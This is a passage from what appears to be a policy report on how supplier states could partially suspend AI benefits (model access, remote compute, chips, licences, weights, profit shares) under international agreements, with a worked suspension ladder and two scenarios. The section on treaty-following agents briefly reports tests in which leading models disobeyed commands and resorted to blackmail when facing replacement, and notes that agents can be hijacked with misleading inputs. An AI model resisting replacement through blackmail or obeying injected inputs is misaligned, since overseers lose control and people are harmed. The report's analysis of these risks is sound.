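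Dennis and colleagues also warned that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries at the time. If a state can buy a similar service elsewhere, suspension only forces it to switch and pay any difference in price. In their report's summary, they recommend that interested governments start with low-risk help, such as basic digital infrastructure, but they do not set out steps for withdrawing it.

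Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, made chips the main benefit. He proposed an International AI Agency to set safety rules and check compliance, backed by a Secure Chips Agreement. Under it, exporters would refuse to supply large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state not complying with the agency's rules. Only a few exporters would have to take part, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

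Belfield wrote that the refusal need not be permanent, since the exporters could reassess a state that came into compliance. His proposal has no deadline or detailed criteria for restoration, and the test has only two results, compliant or not. He also described an option that could serve as an intermediate measure. Manufacturers could make chips with deliberately slow connections to one another, and exporters could sell these to states that they would not trust with ordinary chips. The chips would still work singly or in small groups, but engineers would struggle to combine them for a very large training run.

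### Breach and exit in the draft agreements

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, and believe that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². States outside the agreement could not obtain important AI chips. Parties could, but they would have to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility. In return, they would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

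Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a party accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and the Samoa Agreement allows at least 60 days before formal consultations. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, then examines the case. If it finds a violation, it may require extra monitoring or restrictions, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines because they hoped parties would wait for a ruling before taking such action.

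The council could treat these options as graduated steps, since extra restrictions are milder than the loss of hardware. But Article XI does not match them to the seriousness of the breach, exempt any benefit or include criteria for restoration. The draft has stricter rules for force. A state that takes a Protective Action must normally publish its conditions for stopping, and must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended. Article XI contains no similar duty to lift restrictions or return surrendered chips.

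The council can order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, only by consensus. While it has two members, either can therefore block an inspection of itself, a weakness that snapback was designed to avoid. Each may still use its own satellites and spies.

A party to the MIRI draft must give twelve months' notice before it withdraws. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months for a similar agreement, so that members can leave in time if a state outside the agreement starts to catch up. The fastest builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months.

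The notice period for withdrawal also limits how long consultation can last. If a treaty copied the Samoa Agreement's timetable for serious breaches, a party could normally act only after 150 days. A state that gave four months' notice on the day it received a complaint would leave the treaty about a month before any cut. If the treaty required twelve months' notice, the supplier would have about seven months to apply cuts and negotiate.

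Finke plans for restrictions to loosen in stages. His agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out when the world would be ready for more powerful AI, and members could extend it by two years if they failed to agree. The limit on training would then rise step by step, but for every member at once, not for a single state that had corrected a breach. He assumes that members cannot switch off one another's AI projects and expects them to comply mainly out of concern for their reputations. His recommendation includes no partial suspension of benefits.

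*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the technical means of enforcement in eight proposals, including the MIRI draft, but not their penalties. Three would control exports of AI chips. Only the MIRI draft would also restrict outsiders' access to cloud computing, in which customers rent chips in someone else's data centre. Under the other two, a state that could not import chips might still rent them abroad.

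### Seven benefits compared

How finely a supplier can cut a benefit depends mainly on how much control it keeps after the recipient starts using it. The table compares what is technically possible. Contracts and laws could slow any of these cuts.

| Benefit | What the supplier can reduce | How fast | How selectively | Can the cut be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access through the provider's servers | Number of requests, functions, choice of model | Minutes to days | By customer, function or model | Yes, almost at once |
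| Remote compute | Number of chips, hours, size of job | Minutes to days | By customer or project, less well by purpose | Yes, if the capacity is still free |
| Chip deliveries | Number, generation, speed of connections | From the next shipment, with a slow effect | By country and buyer, until someone resells the chips | Yes, but the recipient has lost time |
| Installed chips | Speed or working hours, if the chips have built-in controls or inspectors are present | At the next licence renewal, or at once if inspectors cut the power | By chip or site, poorly by purpose | Yes, if the controls still work |
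| Model weights | Future versions only | From the next release | By recipient, until someone shares a copy | Yes for future versions |
| Technical help | Courses, visits, advice | Days to weeks | By subject and project | Yes, if the staff are still available |
| Profit shares | Any percentage | From the next payment | By recipient or fund | Yes, in full if the supplier pays arrears |

### Access through the supplier's servers

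When a company offers a model through its own servers, the model stays in the company's data centres. Users send requests and receive answers, so the company can refuse certain requests, limit how many a user can send or move a user to a weaker model.

OpenAI divided a single model in this way in September 2026. It judged that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its own safety framework. It limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, while the public version refused advanced cyber requests but did other work. A supplier could similarly suspend one dangerous function and leave medical or teaching uses alone. But OpenAI set these limits at launch, so the case doesn't show how users react to losing a function they already rely on. Such limits are also imperfect because, as Scher and colleagues point out, people can fairly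 easily word requests to get answers that developers meant to prevent.

A company can also cut off a single customer. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end access for Cursor, a maker of programming tools, after SpaceX bought the company. The proposed cutoff date was 12 November, which gave Cursor 76 days to prepare. Long notice spares a customer's users a sudden interruption, but it weakens the pressure if the customer can find a substitute in that time. Cursor had at least one substitute in the Grok models, which its new owner makes.

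A supplier can easily restore access to a model by reopening an account, but it cannot take back the answers the model has already given. A state could keep the software the model wrote for it, and might use a large store of saved answers to train its own model.

With remote compute, customers run their own programs on the supplier's chips. The supplier can reduce the number of chips or hours by any percentage, or limit how many chips work together, which would stop a large training run but not small jobs. Engineers save copies of a model as they train it, so a pause doesn't have to destroy their work if the supplier gives some warning. But a supplier of compute usually sees less of what the customer is doing than a supplier of a model does, so it is harder for it to stop one use and allow another.

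Microsoft partially cut a customer's cloud services in 2025. On 6 August The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. After a review, Microsoft announced on 25 September that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel.

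The 50 days between the report and the announcement resembled a consultation phase. They gave Microsoft time to check the facts, but according to The Guardian, the unit appeared to have moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first report. A supplier that wants to consult a customer before cutting service could reduce the risk of such a move by blocking very large transfers during the talks while everyday use continues.

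OpenAI and Microsoft acted under their own contracts and policies, not under a treaty. To make similar cuts under an agreement, a government would need the legal power to order companies to make them and to stop companies from making cuts of their own. If a company dropped a foreign customer for commercial reasons, its government could break its promise to a state that had done nothing wrong.

### Chip deliveries and installed chips

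A supplier can stop the next shipment of chips, but the effect on the recipient grows gradually. Suppose a state owns 100,000 chips and expects another 50,000 each year. One year after deliveries stop, it has two-thirds of the chips it would otherwise have had, and after two years it has half.

Belfield expects the pressure to build faster than this because chips are hard to stockpile. Each generation is out of date within years or even months, so a company that stops buying new chips will soon be unable to compete with the leaders. In this way chip deliveries resemble a continuing benefit, although the recipient keeps the chips already delivered.

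His argument is weaker if the worry is a particular dangerous ability rather than who leads. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of AI performance by about two-thirds each year. If that trend continued and the suspended state could obtain the methods, its 100,000 chips could do in two years what would take 900,000 today. The state would fall behind the leaders but still get closer to the dangerous ability. This is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips.

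After delivering chips, the supplier can still withhold repairs and software support, which would gradually reduce the recipient's capacity. It can demand the chips back, but the recipient may refuse, and the supplier may not know where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It had matched just 15 per cent of the total to specific facilities, though it had looked only for large sites.

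The MIRI draft addresses this by gathering chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have constant physical access. Koopmanschap and Barten note that, as a last resort, an operator could cut the power to a whole site from a single point. Such a cut would be quick and easy to reverse. But the site is on the recipient's territory, and the recipient can order the inspectors out, as North Korea did in 2002.

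### Licences for installed chips

A licence built into the chip would let a supplier limit the chip remotely. Belfield describes a small extra processor on the chip that needs a digitally signed certificate, which an outside authority keeps renewing. Without a valid certificate, the chip slows down or stops.

James Petrie published a design for such a system in 2024 that does not require the chip to be online. The chip produces a new random number, which its owner sends to the licensing authority. The authority creates a licence by adding an allowance, such as an amount of computing, and signing the message with a key that only it holds. The chip checks the signature, works until it has used up the allowance and then needs a new licence. Because each licence contains a new number, the owner cannot reuse an old licence.

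The authority could make a partial cut by renewing licences for only 60 per cent of a state's chips, or by giving every chip 60 per cent of its usual allowance. It would not have to find the chips first, since a chip would stop working wherever it was once its licence or allowance ran out.

The length of the licences would determine how quickly a cut takes effect. If licences last 30 days and expire at an even rate, half the chips stop within 15 days of a decision not to renew, and all of them within 30. A 90-day licence would slow the supplier's response to a grave breach, but would protect the recipient from a sudden cut. The supplier could still act quickly in an emergency if it issued shorter licences to the largest clusters, which could do the most damage.

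Licensing is worse at blocking some uses while sparing others. A chip can count its calculations much more easily than it can detect whether they are for reading a hospital scan or training a forbidden model. A supplier could exempt chips registered to hospitals, but the state might then use them for other work. Limiting the connections between chips would help, because most hospital tasks need far fewer chips at once than frontier training does.

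The owner might also defeat the system. Scher and colleagues note that owners of existing chips could refuse to install new firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. Petrie thought a firmware update could let some existing chips support licensing within about a year, but acknowledged that someone with physical access and expensive equipment might get around the licensing. That attack is less worrying if the owner has to repeat it on thousands of chips.

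In 2026, chip licensing is still mainly a proposal. Belfield placed built-in controls in the third phase of his plan, after chip registries and audits, because engineers needed time to develop controls that wouldn't make chips slower, more expensive or less secure. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in July 2026, of which three include offline licensing and four include some kind of kill switch. Their own argument that governments could control known chips still relies on inspectors, cameras, outside measurements and the ability to cut the power.

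Commercial resistance may matter as much as the engineering. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, said in August 2025 that its products had no kill switches and should not have any. Buyers also have good reason to object, because if the licensing authority made a mistake or lost its secret key to a hacker, it could disable hospitals and banks along with the clusters that caused concern.

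### Weights, technical help and money

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable chips. Once a supplier has handed over the weights, it cannot reduce the recipient's use of that version, though it can withhold the next one. If it publishes the weights for anyone to download, it also cannot stop a particular state from getting later copies.

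A supplier might avoid this by providing the weights only in encrypted form, for use inside a protected part of the chip called a secure enclave. It could then withhold the key, much as a licensing authority withholds a renewal. But this would depend on the same kind of hardware security as chip licensing, and a single successful theft of the weights would permanently end the supplier's control over them, whereas an owner who tampered with licensed chips would end the supplier's control over only those chips.

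Technical help lies between these extremes. An AI supplier could sort it by subject, as the IAEA did with Iran's projects in 2007, and cancel a course on training large models but keep one on detecting cyberattacks. The supplier cannot take back what it has already taught engineers, however, and many skills serve both purposes. Data and information about training methods are even harder to withdraw, since one transfer may be all the recipient needs.

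A share of AI profits is the easiest benefit to adjust. Dennis and colleagues mention cash transfers, ownership stakes in AI companies and a global development fund. A supplier can cut a cash transfer by 10 or 40 per cent and later repay everything it withheld. If it has already handed over shares in a company, only the dividends are easy to stop. Money is also hard to restrict to one purpose, because a government that receives it for schools can spend its own school budget on something else.

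Cutting a government's profit share might persuade it to stop a forbidden project, but would not by itself reduce a dangerous capability. Suspending remote compute could stop the project if it ran on the suspended chips. Hungary's government accepted a loss of money, and a government that saw advanced AI as essential to its security might do the same.

### Promises that suppliers might break

The benefits that are easiest to suspend are also the easiest for a supplier to withhold without good reason. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains why a weaker state might not trust a promise to share AI's benefits. As the leading state pulls further ahead, it may gain so much economic and military power that nobody can hold it to the promise. The weaker state may have admitted inspectors or given up its own frontier project years before most of the profits arrive,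 so it has reason to ask for chips and weights at the start, while the supplier has reason to offer remote access.

As a remedy, the article proposes using AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers would design a government's agents to follow its instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. The article suggests that this could make promises to share benefits nearly irrevocable.

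A suspension ladder requires that the supplier be able to interrupt its promise under agreed rules, so the agents would have to follow the ladder too. Suppose a treaty allows a 20 per cent cut in remote compute after 60 days of failed talks, and the supplier's government orders a complete cut on day ten. The agent managing the data centre would refuse that order, but it would make the 20 per cent cut on day 60 if the talks failed.

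The agent would still need to know whether a breach had occurred and whether the talks had failed. Governments could not agree on similar questions when snapback restored the sanctions on Iran, and an agent's opinion is unlikely to settle such disputes. The treaty would need a person or body to decide, and the agent could then carry out the decision.

The supplier could also switch the agent off and give the order to its staff. The agent would seriously constrain the supplier only if other states could detect the replacement or the supplier could not run the service without its agents. Current agents are also not reliable enough. The article cites tests in which leading models disobeyed direct commands and resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, and it warns that attackers can hijack agents with misleading inputs. It focuses on agents that governments deploy and leaves private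 companies' agents for later work, although companies like OpenAI and Microsoft provide most of the services that a supplier state would promise.

Sharing the power to renew chip licences would be a simpler protection. Belfield describes chips that start a frontier training run only if every party approves, which gives each party a veto. To protect recipients, designers could instead let any two of three states sign a renewal. A single hostile supplier could not then shut down the chips of a state that had kept its commitments. But two friendly states could keep a violator's chips running, so choosing the three would be among the hardest parts of the negotiation.

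## A worked suspension ladder for AI access and compute, and the objections to it

The AI proposals leave several matters open, including who may approve a cut. The ladder below illustrates one way drafters could settle them. No government has proposed it, and negotiators would argue about every number in it.

Suppose a group of supplier states makes an agreement with several recipients. Each recipient promises not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, to admit inspectors, and to declare every site with 500 or more AI chips within 30 days of installing them. (Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set an outright limit on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations.) In return, one of these recipients gets access to the suppliers' best models, the use of 20,000 chips in data centres abroad and 5,000 new chips every quarter. The chips are Nvidia H100s,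 or enough of another type to do the same work.

At 400 trillion useful calculations a second per chip, a realistic rate for an H100 during training, 10,000 chips would reach the limit in 29 days and 20,000 in about two weeks. The remote quota alone could therefore be enough to exceed the limit, so the suppliers also cap the number of chips that can work on one job.

### The seven rungs

Three bodies run the ladder. An inspectorate collects evidence and sends data requests. A panel of nine experts decides on breaches and cuts. Its members serve as individuals, like those of Kyoto's enforcement branch. The suppliers choose three, the recipients choose three, and those six choose the other three. A council of all the member governments decides only on termination.

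| Rung | Trigger | Who decides | Review | Restoration criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Data request, no cut | Two records disagree about chips, power use or work done | Head of inspectorate | Day 7 | Documents that explain the difference |
| 2. Consultations, quotas frozen | No answer, or an answer that leaves the difference unexplained | Head of inspectorate | Day 37 | Chip count and work records that match the declaration |
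| 3. No new chips, no access to the most capable model functions | Breach still uncorrected when consultations end | Panel, five votes | Every 30 days | As rung 2, plus a corrected declaration |
| 4. Remote compute down 25% | 30 more days without correction, or a knowingly false declaration | Panel, five votes | Every 30 days | As rung 3, plus successful reruns of sampled work |
| 5. Remote compute down 50% | 30 more days without correction, or obstruction of inspectors | Panel, five votes | Every 30 days | As rung 4, plus 30 days of unobstructed inspection |
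| 6. Exempt health, safety and emergency uses only | A forbidden training run, or refusal of an inspection | Panel, six votes | Every 30 days | Run stopped, chips under monitoring, their past work accounted for |
| 7. Termination | 180 days at rung 6 without meeting the criteria | Council, two-thirds | None | New application |

Cuts made at one rung stay in force at the rungs above it. During consultations, the state keeps its existing quotas, but suppliers hold any chip deliveries that fall due in their warehouses and block very large transfers of data out of their data centres. At rung 3, the state loses access to functions that carry out long programming, cyber or AI research tasks without supervision, but it can still use older models and simpler functions.

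The agreement fixes the size of every cut in advance. The panel cannot change it, and the suppliers cannot add to it because they have accepted the ladder as the only response to these breaches. Most cuts need five votes, so the suppliers' three nominees need support from at least two others. Rung 6 needs six votes, but the recipients' three nominees still cannot block it alone. A state cannot reach rung 6 merely by leaving a paperwork error uncorrected for a long time.

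A cut lapses on its review date unless the panel renews it. But if the state has blocked the inspection the panel needs for its review, the cut continues without a vote.

The urgency exception applies when two independent kinds of evidence point to a training run that could pass the limit before consultations end. Three on-call panel members may then impose rung 5 within 48 hours, and the state has 72 hours to open the site. The cut ends after ten days unless the full panel confirms it.

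When a state meets the restoration criteria, suppliers have seven days to restore its compute. If the panel clears the state, the suppliers also make up all the chips and computing time it missed. A state that broke the rules by mistake gets the withheld chips but not the lost computing time, and a deliberate violator gets half the chips. Any member that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, during which the inspections and the ladder still apply.

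### Evidence for going up and coming down

The lower rungs need evidence that inspectors can already collect. The chip maker knows how many chips it shipped, the recipient declares where they are, and inspectors can count them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that governments could start such inspections immediately, using cameras to check that chips stay where they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as ready for use, but adds that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Between visits, an auditor could direct a live video tour from abroad, which is one of the methods in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). These methods only detect violations, so someone else has to respond to them.

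Finding out what the chips have been used for is harder, and the panel needs to know this before it restores compute at rungs 4 to 6. Scher and Thiergart recommend "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, and inspectors verify enough of it to show that the unverified chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour) are too few for a forbidden run. They can test the register by rerunning samples of the work in a data centre that both sides trust.

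*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to make the register harder to falsify. Equipment on the line between the data centre and the outside world would compute a hash (a short code that changes if the data changes) of all the traffic and record the time. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the hashes. The method covers only known data centres.

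Much of this technology is not ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of their methods needed years of research first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification that states could eventually build. Three use devices attached to the chips or features of the chips themselves, and a determined state could probably get around these until research makes substantial progress. The other three are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. Governments could use them sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chooses its staff for loyalty.

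Until the technology improves, inspectors can partly make up for its limits with more physical access. A ladder that started now could rely on chip counts for its first three rungs. On higher rungs, a state that has stopped misbehaving might still wait a long time for restoration because the evidence is poor. The agreement should therefore specify which substitute evidence the panel will accept.

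Hidden sites are the weakest point. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s), mainly by their cooling equipment. One automated classifier of satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Inspectors cannot rule out that a state has concealed a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

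The restoration criteria cover only the sites and chips in the panel's finding. No state can prove that it has no hidden data centre anywhere, so a criterion that demanded such proof would keep the cut in place for ever. An inquiry into any other suspected site starts with a new data request. A refusal to cooperate is much easier to prove than the absence of hidden sites. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat such a refusal as a procedural breach in itself, in which case the panel would have to establish only that inspectors asked for access and did not get it.

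### A late declaration

On 1 March a contractor for the recipient's science ministry installs 4,000 of the 5,000 chips from the latest delivery. The ministry should declare the site by 31 March but forgets. On 15 May the inspectorate compares the chip maker's delivery records with the state's declarations, finds 4,000 chips undeclared and sends a data request. The ministry replies within the seven days. It gives the address and blames a change of staff, but its work records are incomplete, so consultations begin on 22 May.

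The delay matters because the chips have been in place for 75 days, long enough to run for 7.2 million chip-hours. A forbidden training run needs about 6.9 million, so a harmless explanation is not enough to close the case.

Inspectors visit and count 3,880 chips. The maker confirms from the serial numbers that it received the other 120 back as faulty. The power company's records show that the site drew hardly any electricity until 15 April, which leaves 30 days in which the chips could have done at most 2.9 million chip-hours of work. The ministry's records attribute 2.4 million of these to weather and language models, and reruns of samples match. About half a million chip-hours remain unexplained, which is 7 per cent of what a forbidden run would need. Because several sites can share one training run, inspectors add these to the unexplained hours at the state's other sites, and the total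 is still far too small for a forbidden run.

The consultations end on 10 June without any cut. The delivery due on 1 June now leaves the warehouse, nine days late. The late declaration stays on the state's record, and another within three years would start the process at rung 3.

If the ministry instead withheld its work records, rung 3 would begin on 21 June. The state would lose the best model functions, and the waiting delivery would stay in the warehouse. The 25 per cent cut would follow on 21 July and the 50 per cent cut on 20 August. The ministry could stop the escalation on any of those days by producing the records, which would do it little harm if they showed nothing forbidden.

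### An undeclared training run

In the second case the recipient has secretly gathered 20,000 chips in a disused factory and is training a model on them. This is possible because nobody can account for about a million of the world's AI chips, by Koopmanschap and Barten's rough estimate. The run will pass the limit after fourteen and a half days. On the fifth day an engineer reports it to the inspectorate, and a commercial satellite image shows new cooling towers that the factory's declared business does not need.

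A data request and consultations would end on day 42 of the run, four weeks after the run had passed the limit, so the three panel members on call use the urgency exception. They need the image as well as the engineer's account because a hostile government could invent an informant. On day 7 they impose rung 5, which cuts the state's remote quota to 10,000 chips, and demand access by day 10.

If the state opens the factory on day 10, inspectors cut the power, save the records and put the partly trained model under seal. The run has used 69 per cent of the permitted calculations. The full panel then moves the state to rung 6 because it hid the site and planned a forbidden run. Once the chips are in a monitored facility and inspectors have accounted for their past work, the state gets most of its compute back. A 25 per cent cut remains for another six months, because without it the state might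 decide that trying again was worth the risk.

If the state refuses, the panel moves it to rung 6 at once and its remote quota falls to the 2,000 chips that serve exempt uses. The run continues because it uses the state's own chips, and it passes the limit about four days later. The ladder can penalize the breach and offer the state a way to regain its benefits, but it cannot stop the run. Chips with licensing might stop it, but the state smuggled its chips from a source that left the licensing out.

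After the run, inspectors could verify that the chips were under monitoring, but not that every copy of the finished model had been deleted. The restoration criteria should therefore not depend on deletion. They could require the state to hand over a copy so that the suppliers can test what the model can do.

The engineer might also be wrong. Koopmanschap and Barten note that power use alone does not identify an AI data centre, and cite 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. Suppose inspectors enter the factory on day 8 and find a cryptocurrency mine, and the suppliers restore the quota on day 9. The state has lost the use of 10,000 chips for two days, so the suppliers owe it 480,000 chip-hours and an apology. The false accusation does not go on the state's record.

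### Consultations and the pace of AI

One objection is that ladders are too slow for AI. Cotonou allowed up to 120 days, about four months, of consultations. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates that the length of software tasks the best models can complete had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with the newest model included. The estimate uses data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and measures length by how long the tasks take people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) also put the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven.

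At that pace, task length would almost double during a full Cotonou consultation. It would grow by about 23 per cent in the 37 days before the illustrative ladder's first cut, and by about 74 per cent in total by the 50 per cent cut on day 97.

Four months is a rough figure. AISI's own estimate of the doubling time, based on cyberattack tasks, was eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. AISI had timed human experts on little more than a third of its tasks and estimated how long the rest would take them. Only six tasks took people eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of these, so the test could no longer measure the models' limits. AISI also restricted how much text a model could process on each task, which made results comparable but understated what models could do.

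Newer evidence is mixed. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR found most useful.

Progress looks slower on messy work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the blogger Ramez Naam, uses such company data to argue that the length of real tasks AI can complete is growing far more slowly than benchmark trends predict. METR's latest tests included open-ended work, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon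 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The title of METR's update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

The doubling time also describes the best models anywhere, but a state that keeps its promise not to train such models gets better ones only from its suppliers. If rung 3 withholds new functions from that state for four months, the state falls about one doubling behind. Fast progress therefore makes this cut stronger against a state that depends on its suppliers and weaker against one that is secretly training its own models.

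A two-week training run is a bigger problem for the timetable than a four-month doubling time, because the run could end before a 30-day consultation does. Drafters could shorten consultations to a week, but an honest ministry might then lose its chips before it had found its records. They should instead keep 30 days for ordinary breaches and use the urgency exception for training runs. The agreement should also require a review of the training limit and the list of withheld functions every four months, because both will go out of date.

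Fixed deadlines also reduce the risk that governments put off an unpleasant decision, as the Europeans did for years before using snapback against Iran. But the deadlines start running only when somebody finds evidence. If the engineer in the second case had kept quiet for ten more days, the run would have finished before the inspectorate heard of it.

### Forbidden work under an exempt label

Hospitals, weather services and forbidden training projects can all use the same chips. At rung 6 the recipient keeps 2,000 remote chips for exempt uses. If it could connect them all and divert them to one training run, the run would reach the limit in 145 days, and the exemption would have supplied the compute for the breach that the cut was meant to punish.

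The suppliers can reduce this risk by providing exempt benefits as finished services where possible. A hospital can send scans to a model in the supplier's data centre without controlling any chips. For users that must run their own programs, the suppliers can limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections within each group but very slow ones to the outside. Such a group can handle users' requests efficiently but cannot contribute efficiently to a large training run. Working alone, 128 chips would need more than six years to reach the limit.

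Each exempt user would also have a quota based on its use over the previous year, with an allowance for emergencies. If a hospital's use suddenly tripled, it would lead to a data request unless there was an epidemic. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists AI use in a particular industry, such as healthcare, among the things a verification system could check.

Slow connections offer less protection if engineers learn to train across them. Scher and Thiergart already worry that groups of about 5,000 chips at separate sites could jointly do a large training run, and better methods could lower that number.

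Even if suppliers could verify that the exempt chips abroad ran only medical work, the state could move its hospitals' work onto them from its own chips and use the freed chips for something else. Suppliers could limit the exemption to work that already ran on remote chips before the dispute, but that would penalise a country for having kept its hospital computing at home. Sparing patients probably means accepting some diversion of this kind.

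### Who loses first

Cuts in a national quota can affect companies and universities long before ministers notice them. Baker and colleagues similarly complain that American controls on chip exports to more than a dozen countries affect harmless uses as well as the military ones they target. If the recipient's government decides how to share out a cut, it can protect its own projects and pass the whole loss to firms or political opponents.

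The agreement could set the order of cuts instead. Suppose government bodies use 6,000 of the 20,000 remote chips, companies and universities use 12,000, and exempt users have 2,000. The 25 per cent cut removes 5,000 chips, and the suppliers can take them all from the government's share. The 50 per cent cut removes 10,000, made up of the government's 6,000 and 4,000, or a third, of those used by companies and universities. The companies and universities would get 14 days' warning and time to save their work.

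Governments can get around this order too. A ministry that loses its compute may rent some from a local company that still has a quota, or seize it. Suppliers can ban resale and look for sudden changes in what a company does, but they will miss some cases. A ministry can also do without AI services for a while if its own chips are enough for its priorities, so a cut limited to government may achieve little.

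Firms would still suffer at rung 6, and nothing can stop the government from blaming foreigners for it, as Mugabe did in Zimbabwe. The suppliers' best answer is to publish the panel's finding and the steps that would restore each benefit, with quantities. Hungary's voters could compare the reforms with the money on offer. Publishing this information would help less in a country without a free press or elections.

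### Chips and weights that stay

Every delivery reduces the share of the recipient's compute that the suppliers can suspend. After two years the recipient has received 40,000 chips and can use another 20,000 abroad. Rung 5 removes a sixth of this total, and rung 6 removes 30 per cent. After five years with the same quota, the recipient has 100,000 chips at home, and rung 6 removes only 15 per cent of its total.

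The suppliers could split each quarter's growth equally, delivering 2,500 chips and adding 2,500 to the remote quota. After five years the state would have 50,000 chips at home and 70,000 abroad. If exempt uses kept a tenth of the remote chips, rung 6 would take away 63,000, a little over half of the total. Suppliers could also use offline licences to cut the state's use of the chips at home, once engineers have shown that the licensing is secure.

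A recipient would have good reason to resist this arrangement, because it removes some of the protection that chips at home provide against a supplier that breaks its promises. Placing part of the remote quota in a third country would help, as would requiring several parties to approve any cut. Baker and colleagues recommend such approval wherever a verification tool can also enforce a penalty.

Under the illustrative agreement, states receive no model weights, but a state may steal them or download published ones. A state that already has a capable model needs chips mainly to run it, which takes far less compute than training. Even halving that state's compute may leave the most dangerous abilities untouched.

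### Exit and substitutes

A state under suspension may give notice of withdrawal and look for other suppliers. The twelve-month notice period helps only if the state respects it. North Korea expelled inspectors while its formal obligations still applied, and another government could do the same.

Replacing the chips would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. They do not expect this concentration to disappear in the next few years. So if an agreement includes the governments of those companies, its threat to stop deliveries can stay credible for some time.

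Remote compute is easier to replace because a developer can rent capacity in another country, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out. The board describes a possible remedy in which developers notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and compute providers check the notification before letting the run start. Members of the agreement could require this of every provider on their territory and extend it to customers from suspended states. Providers in countries outside the agreement could ignore it, and a suspension would bring them new business.

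The suppliers can also make it more attractive to return by setting withheld chips aside, so that the reward grows as the dispute goes on. A recipient at rung 3 has 10,000 chips waiting after two missed deliveries and 20,000 after four. In Hungary's case, the reward for reform shrank over time because the money gradually expired. The suppliers would have to replace old chips with newer ones of equal computing power, or the reward would lose its value.

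If the reward grows over time, a state might wait for a larger one, but it would go without the chips in the meantime, and a deliberate violator would get only half of them. The reward is also worth little to a government that believes a frontier model of its own would decide a war or keep it in power. Such a government might join the agreement, collect chips for several years and leave when it had enough. Smaller deliveries would limit how much it could collect, but they would give honest states less reason to join.
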